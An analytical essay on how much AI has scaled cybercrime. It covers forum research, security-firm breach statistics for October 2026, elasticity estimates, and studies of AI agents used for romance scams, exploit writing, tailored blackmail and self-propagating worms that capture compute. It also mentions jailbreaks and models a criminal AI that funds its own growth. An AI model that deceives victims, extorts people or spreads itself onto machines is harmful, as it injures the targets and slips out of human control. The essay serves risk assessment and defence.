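In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, studied what criminals write to one another about AI. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for terms such as "GPT" and "vibe coding" (getting an AI to write a program from plain-language instructions). The search returned 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

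Software sorted the discussions into topics, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely. A small AI model had flagged 2,603 of these as relevant to vibe coding. The other 600 came from random samples, half of them spread across the topics. The random samples were essential because the flagged discussions made vibe coding look far more common than it was. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

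Researchers studying cybercrime forums found a great deal of interest in AI but few signs that it had changed much. No AI-related topic drew more than 100 new discussions in a month. Forum members asked for free access to "dark AI" chatbots, which sellers advertise as willing to help with crime, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

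AI helped people who could already program. They used it instead of searching the web when doing routine coding, much of it for legitimate jobs and hobbies. Beginners got little from it because they couldn't spot or fix its mistakes. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw.

AI made the most difference to schemes that were already automated and earned little per attempt. Some forum members filled websites with AI-written articles to collect advertising money, and others generated e-books to sell, often earning a few hundred dollars a week. Romance scammers used AI to talk to more victims at once, or to make fake photos and voices for a smaller number of victims.

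These schemes show how output can grow while revenue doesn't. Website owners complained that each site earned less as people turned to chatbots and Google's AI summaries, so they used AI to produce more sites. If an owner doubles the number of sites and each earns half as much, revenue stays the same. Romance scammers believed they had a similar problem, because some potential victims now talked to AI companions instead and the rest had become more suspicious.

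Hughes and colleagues later added discussions up to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers did. It became the normal way to work but didn't bring extra profit. Many announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some fraudsters mentioned doing low-paid manual work to top up their income.

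In a summary the University of Edinburgh published in May 2026, Ben Collier told the industry not to panic yet. He thought the immediate danger came from companies adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little skill. The study's data all predate the autumn surge, so they don't show whether his advice still holds.

### Why capable models changed so little

One explanation is that a lack of programming skill never held most criminals back, so a model that writes better code does little to help them. Hughes and colleagues point out that criminals already had plenty of ready-made scripts and could rent whole services. Success depended more on running the business, which meant managing accounts and customers, avoiding detection and cashing out.

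This seems to contradict the scaling argument's premise that skilled labour limits cybercrime, but the labour could be scarce without being especially skilled. An agent can take over the tedious search for neglected systems, which a chatbot that answers coding questions can't do.

Criminals may also not yet have had the right tools, since the study found almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal operations. RAND's hacking tests support this explanation. Novices gained no significant advantage from 2025's models, but an agent with a newer model later solved the same challenges with little guidance.

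Safeguards probably helped too. By late 2024, forum members were frustrated that jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) usually stopped working within days. They could run open-weight models instead, but found them slower and much less useful. Both obstacles shrank in 2026 as open-weight models improved.

Successful criminals may have been using AI and keeping quiet about it. CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses private groups and the largest gangs. Hughes and colleagues reply that if a method worked, people would normally have started selling tools and guides for it on the forums. That argument is weaker for AI than for older tools, because a criminal who can get what they need from a mainstream AI company has no reason to buy it on a forum. Hughes and colleagues themselves report that when forum members asked for bots that behave like people,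 others told them to use the mainstream companies' agents.

The later record best fits the explanation that suitable tools arrived late. Attacks rose in the autumn of 2026, after agentic attack frameworks became widely available. Martin reports that the NCSC thinks the frameworks make attackers more capable, even though a typical attacker already had access to the hacking tools the agents use. This suggests the gain came from automating work criminals already knew how to do.

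### No clear rise by the summer of 2026

British figures up to August 2026 are hard to interpret. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports that the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) reports 80 for the following year.

Taken at face value, these numbers mean that serious attacks more than doubled and then fell by 61%. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told a conference during the second of those years that the rate was still about four a week. At that rate the count would pass 80 within five months, which is hard to reconcile with such a fall. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents. Horne also said that foreign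 governments were behind most of these attacks, so the count is a poor measure of crime for profit in any case.

The way attackers got in is a better sign of change. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites the telecoms company Verizon's finding that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. We would expect this if AI made flaws easier to exploit. But that share can rise even when the total number of breaches doesn't.

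Meanwhile, AI was helping software makers find flaws at a record rate. In September, Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, but experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Horne warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents could follow in the coming months.

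On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no number. The rise had therefore begun before Horne's warning, though the agency did not report it publicly until three weeks after the warning. The two statements may both be right, since AI-assisted attacks could increase a lot while remaining a small part of the total.

### The surge in October

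The best figures for the autumn come from the Reuters survey of 16 companies published by Claims Journal. Most of the companies are security firms that investigate breaches for clients. Many put October's rise in breaches at 30% to 100%, but they didn't all measure the same thing.

| Company | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | Average for 2026 |
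| Kroll | +72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Up by about two thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | +60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | +41%, with no more severe incidents | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | +27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | No change | October 2025 |

The median change across these 11 companies was a rise of about two thirds. The survey did not weight the companies by size, and clients of security firms are not typical victims, so the rise across the economy could be quite different.

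Security companies profit from alarm, which is a reason to be careful with their numbers. Hughes and colleagues warn that the industry has clear incentives to present small experiments as a major trend. In April, for example, Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reported that 87% of security professionals were seeing more AI-driven threats. Darktrace sells defenses against such threats, and its survey of more than 1,500 people recorded their impressions rather than counting attacks.

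Sophos and Huntress reported no surge in the Reuters survey, and their answers are more credible because reporting one would have brought them attention. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders, and described the 41% rise his firm reported as part of a year-long climb. If incidents were already climbing before the frameworks spread, the frameworks can't explain the whole increase.

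Rapid7's figures also suggest that the additional break-ins were less serious. If one incident in ten was serious a year earlier and the number of serious incidents stayed level, the rest must have risen by about 46% for the total to rise 41%. An AI that searches exhaustively for old weaknesses would probably produce this pattern, because it would break into many more neglected systems without getting much further into well-defended ones.

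The numbers also tend to grow as news outlets repeat them. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, first says that breaches have doubled since last year, then gives an increase of 30% to 100%. Readers who stop at the first sentence will mistake the top of the range for the average.

### Calls for help are not break-ins

Some companies reported requests for help rather than attacks they found. GuidePoint Security received five times as many calls from regular customers asking for its investigators, and Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, received three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. Most firms reported much smaller increases in incidents.

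One reason is that worried customers call even when nobody has attacked them. In October, researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites depend on. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes a rush of customers asking whether the flaws affected them. Staff at Armadin, a security firm, spent days testing hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work.

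A shortage of investigators also inflates the number of requests. A victim turned away by one firm will call another, so one break-in can appear in several firms' figures. If the average victim used to call 1.2 firms and now calls 2, requests will rise by 67% even if break-ins do not.

Counts of completed cases can instead understate the growth in break-ins. A fully booked firm can't take on more work, so its case count will stop rising even if break-ins keep increasing. For example, Sygnia's case count doesn't include the victims it turned away in October.

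The time of year also matters, because ransomware gangs had just returned from their usual summer lull, Justin Timothy of GuidePoint told Sabin. Comparing October with the previous October largely removes this effect, but Cisco compared October with the rest of 2026. Either way, October is only one month, and the PHP flaws may have caused a temporary peak.

### Overload raises harm faster than intrusions

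When investigators are in short supply, harm can grow faster than the number of break-ins. A company usually needs investigators to find out how the attackers got in, remove them and restore its systems safely. The longer it waits for this help, the more business it loses.

In a hypothetical example, security firms can handle 100 new cases a month and normally receive 90. Each victim gets help at once, and its systems are down for 10 days. Break-ins then rise by two thirds to 150 a month. The firms take on 100 cases, and the other 50 victims wait or look elsewhere, so their systems are down for 30 days.

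| | Before | After | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins per month | 90 | 150 | 1.7 |
| Victims who get prompt help | 90 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Victims who have to wait | 0 | 50 | – |
| Total days of disruption | 900 | 2,500 | 2.8 |

Disruption has nearly tripled, and its elasticity with respect to break-ins is 2. Each extra break-in added 10 days of disruption while the firms had spare capacity, and 30 days once they had none.

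The cases also seem to be getting harder. Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, told Sabin that investigations one consultant could once handle now need teams of five to 20. Sophos's incident count stayed flat, but its billable hours rose by 23%. If every case in the example took 23% more work, the firms could handle only about 81 a month. Nine of the original 90 victims would then have to wait, and disruption would rise by a fifth even with no more break-ins. With 150 break-ins, disruption would be 3.2 times the original level.

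False alarms have the same effect, because someone testing an exploit that doesn't work can't help a real victim. Some harm requires no intrusion. Governments in Europe took websites offline on 21 October as a precaution against the PHP flaws, and people who needed those sites lost access.

Security firms can respond by hiring, moving staff from other work and automating part of their investigations. Palo Alto Networks was already moving staff, but its subcontractors had no spare capacity either, and some defenders expected the struggle to last 12 to 18 months. Criminals can also run out of staff, and one gang was too busy to collect a ransom. A gang in that position still does the full harm but earns nothing until it gets round to the victim.

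There are no figures yet for how much harm the surge caused. Annual totals are large and uncertain, and a single attack can noticeably change them. Constantin reports that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations an estimated £14.7 billion a year, and that the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone put the direct costs of a 2025 attack at about £196 million. One such attack would add more to a month's harm than hundreds of small break-ins.

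### Little sign of the surge in criminal revenue

Revenue figures for October are even scarcer. Coveware's latest ransom figures end in September, when payment rates were still near historic lows. The FBI has not yet published its figures for 2026.

Stolen cryptocurrency is easier to follow because blockchains are public, but a few huge thefts dominate the totals. The theft from Binance in October was worth nearly a third of all the losses the FBI recorded in 2025, so including it produces a sharp rise in criminal revenue that month. But the FBI blames a group working for North Korea, and there is little evidence that AI carried out the theft.

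The same problem affects smaller totals. By Binance's count, thefts from decentralised finance in April 2026 came to more than half the total for 2025. The theft from Kelp DAO appears to account for nearly half of April's total, and the FBI blames North Korea for that one as well. How much ordinary criminals earned in the autumn is still unknown.

### A rough elasticity

A first estimate of the elasticity is the logarithm of the growth in crime divided by the logarithm of the growth in AI's ability. The table uses AISI's measure of task length for AI's ability, which rises 5.9-fold a year. The newest models have exceeded that trend, so the estimate for intrusions in 2026 may be a little too high.

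| Measure of output | Best available figure | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | A "marked rise" since September 2026, with no number | Unknown |
| Intrusions | Up by about two thirds from October 2025 to October 2026 | 0.29 |
| Criminal revenue | Victims' losses, mostly to fraud, up 26% from 2024 to 2025 | 0.13 |
| Harm to victims | The same 26%, which leaves out the surge | 0.13 |

The elasticity of intrusions depends heavily on which company's figures one trusts. It would be 0 using Sophos's or Huntress's figures, 0.15 if intrusions rose by 30%, 0.39 if they doubled, and 0.62 if they tripled, as in Sygnia's figures. If harm grew as it did in the example of the overloaded firms, its elasticity would be 0.58, twice that of intrusions.

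All of these numbers are well below 1, but they are weak evidence against the scaling argument. They are too high, because they count all the growth in crime as caused by AI. They also compare crime with what the best models could do, and few criminals were using those models as agents in 2025. If hardly anyone used the new ability, the low elasticity for that year mainly reflects slow adoption, and we can learn little from it about what happens when a gang runs more copies of a model.

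The scaling argument is about how much AI cognition criminals use, and no one has measured that. It seems to have grown very quickly in the autumn. For example, most of the exposed Artex control panels first appeared after Artex's creator withdrew the framework in October, though the number of panels doesn't show how much work each one did.

The estimate depends heavily on how much criminals' use of AI is assumed to have grown. For a two-thirds rise in intrusions, the elasticity is 0.46 if their use tripled, 0.22 if it grew tenfold and 0.11 if it grew a hundredfold.

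Even these figures could be consistent with proportional growth, because most intrusions a year ago probably involved little or no AI. Suppose AI played a part in two of every 100 intrusions in October 2025, about its share of complaints to the FBI that year. If the total rose to 167 a year later, and AI was involved in all 67 of the extra intrusions, then AI-assisted intrusions rose from two to 69, or about 34-fold. If criminals' use of AI also grew 34-fold, the AI-assisted part of cybercrime grew in proportion, as the scaling argument predicts, even though total intrusions rose by only two thirds.

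The figures for October 2027 should be more informative, because AI-assisted intrusions would no longer be such a small part of the total. If criminals used ten times as much AI by then and the scaling argument held, the 69 AI-assisted intrusions would become 690, and the total would rise nearly fivefold. If the total instead rose by another two thirds, the elasticity of AI-assisted intrusions would be only about 0.4.

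## Could a more capable AI remove these limits itself?

A more capable AI could remove many of these limits, because much of the work that holds criminals back is cognitive. AI can already build many of the tools, and in one small trial it won people's trust better than human operators did. There is much less evidence that it can bargain for a ransom, launder money or hire people. Even an AI that could do all of this would have to wait for people to respond, get past identity checks and compete with rivals for a limited number of victims.

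### When the bottleneck is thinking work

The hypothetical gang with a hundred copies of an AI had too few negotiators and then too few launderers. An AI that could do both jobs would remove both bottlenecks. In the CES function, each job the AI learns moves work from the other inputs into cognition. This is the best objection to the evidence that cybercrime grows less than in proportion to cognition, because that evidence comes from AI that could do only part of the work.

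A more capable AI might also help criminals in several ways at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates harm by multiplying four factors: the number of criminals, the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage when it does. If ten times as much cognition doubled all four, harm would rise 16-fold, an elasticity of 1.2. Zhuo and colleagues expect gains of this kind because an agent could attack more victims and tailor each attack to what it finds inside the victim's network.

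### Building tools and bargaining

The best support for this reply comes from tool-building. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues had a model search 200 little-used browser extensions for flaws, for $270. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were highly severe. Models at the time couldn't turn these flaws into working exploits, partly because they refused some of the necessary steps, so the researchers checked each flaw by hand.

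A year later, models could write exploits for much harder targets. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's results for a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The need for skilled people used to limit this work, and a better model largely removed that limit. However, most criminals can't use Mythos Preview, and the open-weight models they can use may still be weaker at this task.

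There is less evidence about negotiation. AI has already set ransoms and written extortion emails, but neither the 2025 case involving Claude nor the JadePuffer attack is evidence that it can bargain with a company's executives until they pay.

### Winning a victim's trust

The most detailed evidence on persuasion is about romance baiting, in which scammers befriend or court a victim online for weeks or months, then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers write the messages.

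*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 scam insiders and five victims, conducted between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, in which 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust, mostly by following scripts. The other 13% persuaded victims to invest, laundered the money and ran the operation.

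All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. A few operations were testing whether one worker could use AI to chat with several victims at once. But nobody reported an AI that ran the whole trust-building stage, let alone a complete scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI service.

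That obstacle has probably shrunk. Suppose an agent sends a victim 100 messages a day for 60 days and uses 5,000 tokens on each, for a total of 30 million tokens. At the price AISI gave in July 2026 for long hacking runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, this would cost about 36 cents. Conversations may cost more per token than hacking runs, but even $10 would be small compared with a victim's losses, which often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Managers told workers not to use Chinese models because they feared government surveillance, but a syndicate could avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on its own servers.

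Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could do the trust-building. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

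This trial probably overstates the AI's advantage over real scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while compound workers may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The human partners and the AI also recommended different apps, so some volunteers may have just preferred one app. The volunteers risked no money and had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many real targets never reply. Still, the models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may well be more persuasive.

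Even if AI did all the trust-building, a scam compound might not grow much. If the syndicate dismissed the 87% of staff who had done that work, it would save money but could handle more victims only if the other staff had time to spare. If it instead retrained them for the remaining work, Amdahl's law suggests it could handle at most 7.7 times as many victims. The limit would be higher if some of that work, such as maintaining the fake investment sites, served all victims at once.

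Insiders in all the interviews said senior specialists handled the final stage, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep this role even when AI does the rest. That is plausible for now, but if an AI became better than the specialists at getting victims to invest, syndicates would have the same reason to replace them as to replace the other workers.

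### Extortion tailored to each victim

AI could also increase what criminals earn from each break-in. Carlini and colleagues point out that criminals have had to choose between attacking many people in the same way and studying one rich target closely. Ransomware takes the first approach because almost everyone wants their files back, but a victim might pay more to keep a secret than to recover files. A language model can read everything on each victim's computer to look for such a secret.

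They tested this on the Enron emails by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet each of the 150 employees' messages and asking it to describe the people that employee wrote to. The model correctly identified one employee who was having an affair with a colleague. No other model they tried could do this reliably, and processing all the emails this way would cost several thousand dollars.

Other searches gave mixed results. For about $15, a model searched 680 recordings of Enron phone calls and meetings and found three discussions that clearly incriminated the company. Another searched a million internet images and found 12 that contained real financial information, at a cost of about a cent per image, or more than $800 per find. Carlini and colleagues concluded that some of these attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but expected prices to fall. By 2025, GPT-4o mini was already better than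 the original GPT-4 at finding passwords and cost less than a hundredth as much.

Carlini, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that nearly everyone probably has a secret that a criminal could use for blackmail. The Enron test doesn't show this, since it found one affair among 150 people. But the test was limited to work emails and questions about relationships, and a personal computer would probably reveal more.

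Finding a secret does not guarantee payment, and the researchers did not test whether victims would pay. As with stolen company data, victims cannot know whether the blackmailer will keep quiet after being paid. Most individuals also have much less money than a company. If each victim paid $2,000, a gang would need more than 500 of them to match one average ransom in Coveware's sample. Tailored extortion could therefore lead to many more victims without a comparable rise in revenue.

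### Laundering money and hiring people

Nobody has shown that AI can launder money or recruit helpers on a large scale, but cryptocurrency would make both easier. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, note that an agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank account or a legal identity. It can also offer payment for a job through a smart contract, which pays automatically when someone meets its conditions, so the helper doesn't have to trust the agent.

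A smart contract could solve part of the trust problem that divided the criminals in the Change Healthcare attack. It could have split the ransom automatically if both sides had agreed to use it and the victim had paid into it. Smart contracts work less well when someone has to do a job offline. A contract can't detect whether a money mule has handed over cash, so someone has to report it, and the criminals have to trust that person.

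Agents have had some success with money, but they also make expensive mistakes. Marino and Juels mention one that promoted a novelty cryptocurrency until its own holding was worth more than $1 million. Another sent someone $450,000 instead of a $100 tip, and an attacker tricked a third into sending $100,000. Most cryptocurrency payments are irreversible, which keeps banks from recovering stolen money but also means a gang can't undo its agent's mistakes.

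The main remaining controls apply where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods, because many exchanges must check their customers' identities. An AI could find exchanges with lax checks faster than a person, but it can't make an exchange accept a customer.

### Can attacks capture their own compute?

If an AI could steal all the compute it needed, the cost of compute would not limit its growth. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, using a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. An open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics chip (GPU) controlled the worm. They released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, five of which represented computers with a GPU that could run the model.

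In 15 seven-day runs, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network. The number of infected machines rose at a roughly steady rate at first, then more slowly as the worm ran out of easy targets.

The test network was much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one known weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm's model also ran entirely on a shared pool of GPUs in these runs, not on captured machines. In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the worm set up its model and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The study therefore shows that an attack can capture compute, but not that it can keep going on captured compute alone. Many companies' networks probably have few suitable GPUs, so a worm could infect hundreds of computers and gain little extra capacity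 to run its model.

### The growth loop

A criminal AI that pays for its compute could still grow by spending its revenue on more compute. Whether this loop continues depends on the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute. For example, if monthly revenue is ten times the square root of compute spending, with both in thousands of dollars, the elasticity is 0.5.

| Compute spending | Revenue | Profit |
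|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 64 | 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 400 | 200 | −200 |

Profit peaks at a spending level of 25, so a gang that wants the most profit will stop there. Profit falls to zero at 100. A gang that spends all its revenue on compute will go from 1 to 10, then to 32, 56 and 75, and approach 100 without passing it. The loop levels off even if nobody arrests the criminals or improves defences against them.

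With proportional returns, a gang that reinvests its revenue in compute keeps growing as long as each dollar spent brings in more than a dollar. If revenue is always ten times spending, then $1,000 of compute brings in $10,000, which buys enough compute to bring in $100,000. The sixth round would bring in $1 billion, about as much as all ransoms in 2023. If each dollar of compute brought in only 90 cents, the gang would shrink with every round.

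A loop with less than proportional returns can also run for a long time. If revenue still starts at ten times spending but the elasticity is 0.75, profit vanishes at 10,000 units of spending instead of 100. At an elasticity of 0.9, it vanishes at 10 billion units, or $10 trillion a month. The gang would run out of victims long before that. An elasticity only slightly below 1 makes almost no practical difference, although a low one can stop the loop early.

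Cheaper compute and better models can restart a loop that has stopped. In the square-root example, if the price of compute halves, profit falls to zero at a spending level of 200 instead of 100. If a better model doubles the revenue from any given amount of spending, profit falls to zero at 400. Stolen compute removes the spending limit, but a hundred times as many captured machines would bring in only ten times the revenue.

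### Rivals and a shrinking pool of victims

One gang's elasticity can be much higher than that of cybercrime as a whole, because gangs compete for the same victims. Suppose 1,000 companies are vulnerable to extortion, and ten gangs each extort 20 a year. Every victim improves its security enough to keep the gangs out, but another 200 companies become vulnerable each year, so the total stays at 1,000. If some gangs then use ten times as much AI, they can extort ten times as many companies, as long as enough vulnerable ones remain.

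| | Victims per gang in the first year | Victims per gang a year, once the pool runs down |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses more AI | 20 | 20 |
| One gang uses ten times as much | 200 for that gang, 20 for each rival | 105 for that gang, about 11 for each rival |
| All ten use ten times as much | 100 | 20 |

A gang that scales up alone gets ten times as many victims in the first year, in line with the scaling argument. If all ten scale up, each gets only five times as many in the first year, and from the second year each is back to 20 victims a year while using ten times as much AI. No gang can safely stay at its current scale, because if the other nine scaled up, it would get only about 11 victims in the first year and two a year after that.

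In this example, saturation allows a surge in crime but not a lasting rise, because the number of victims eventually depends on how fast companies become vulnerable. Real victims don't always fix their security, so criminals can extort some of them again. The pool of potential victims can also grow, because criminals may use a better model to break into companies that were safe from earlier ones, and tailored extortion could make individuals worth attacking. But the pool shrinks faster if companies that haven't been breached yet also improve their security or decide never to pay.

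Harm may keep rising after revenue levels off. If two gangs broke into the same company, it would have to pay for both recoveries even if it could afford only one ransom. Multiplying the four factors in Murray and colleagues' method can therefore overstate growth in criminal revenue, because twice as many criminals won't earn twice as much if they are competing for the same payments.

Saturation can also make human work more valuable. On the forums Hughes and colleagues studied, some people in the online sex trade thought chatbots had become so common that a real person could charge more. If fraud victims also learn to distrust automated messages, scammers may have to use people again for their most promising targets.

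### Automated gangs that fight each other

In a scenario that Hughes and colleagues call the "Stand-Alone Complex", after part of the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, criminals could buy a "crime gang in a box", a set of AI agents that carries out most of an operation. One person could then do what used to take a whole group.

They expect these automated gangs to come into conflict because many cybercriminals, such as ransomware gangs and people who run networks of infected computers, need the same machines to infect, servers and ways to take payment. Sellers of criminal services also compete for customers. If automation lets each gang expand faster, they will start competing sooner and have more reason to attack each other or develop new technology to get ahead.

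Conflict between gangs would use up some of the extra cognition. A gang might assign some of its agents to defend its servers or take over a rival's infected machines, which brings in no money from new victims. Ordinary companies wouldn't necessarily benefit, since a gang that captured a rival's infected machines could extort their owners again.

The scenario is hypothetical, and Hughes and colleagues don't predict it. They expect that people would still have some work to do, because the tools would be unreliable and gangs would have to keep adapting to the police, technology companies and one another. They found only hints of the scenario in forum discussions up to July 2026, mostly among people who used automation to get round the defences of social media and advertising platforms. Agentic attack frameworks spread widely only after that.

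### Limits that more thinking cannot remove

Some crimes can't go faster than the people they depend on. In the romance-baiting trial, Gressel and colleagues made the agent delay its replies, sometimes by minutes, and go offline at night, because constant instant replies would have seemed artificial. Better persuasion might shorten a scam that takes two months, but the victim would still need time to form an attachment and move money.

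Legal identity is another limit, though criminals can partly get round it. Scammers in the compounds paid $70 to $100 for each identity they used to set up dating and social media profiles. At that price, 10,000 profiles would cost up to $1 million, and the platforms could close them after the first complaints. Even an AI that forged documents perfectly couldn't stop a bank from asking customers to visit a branch.

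An AI can't create victims with money by thinking harder. Romance-baiting scammers already ask about a target's job and investments early on, and drop people who can't pay much. An AI could find the remaining wealthy targets faster, but a scam can't take savings that someone has already lost to another, however persuasive it is. Once the AI had run through the wealthy targets, it would have to move on to poorer ones.

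The physical world also limits criminals, though AI may weaken some of these limits. A scam compound needs buildings, food and guards, and police can raid it. Replacing its workers with software would remove most of what police can find, which could help a syndicate more than the savings on labour. But the software must run on somebody's computers, which need chips and electricity. The people who collect the money also have to live somewhere, and police can arrest them.

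These limits affect small cryptocurrency thefts much less than other crimes. A more capable AI could therefore avoid many of the limits by choosing such thefts, until it had emptied the wallets it could get into.
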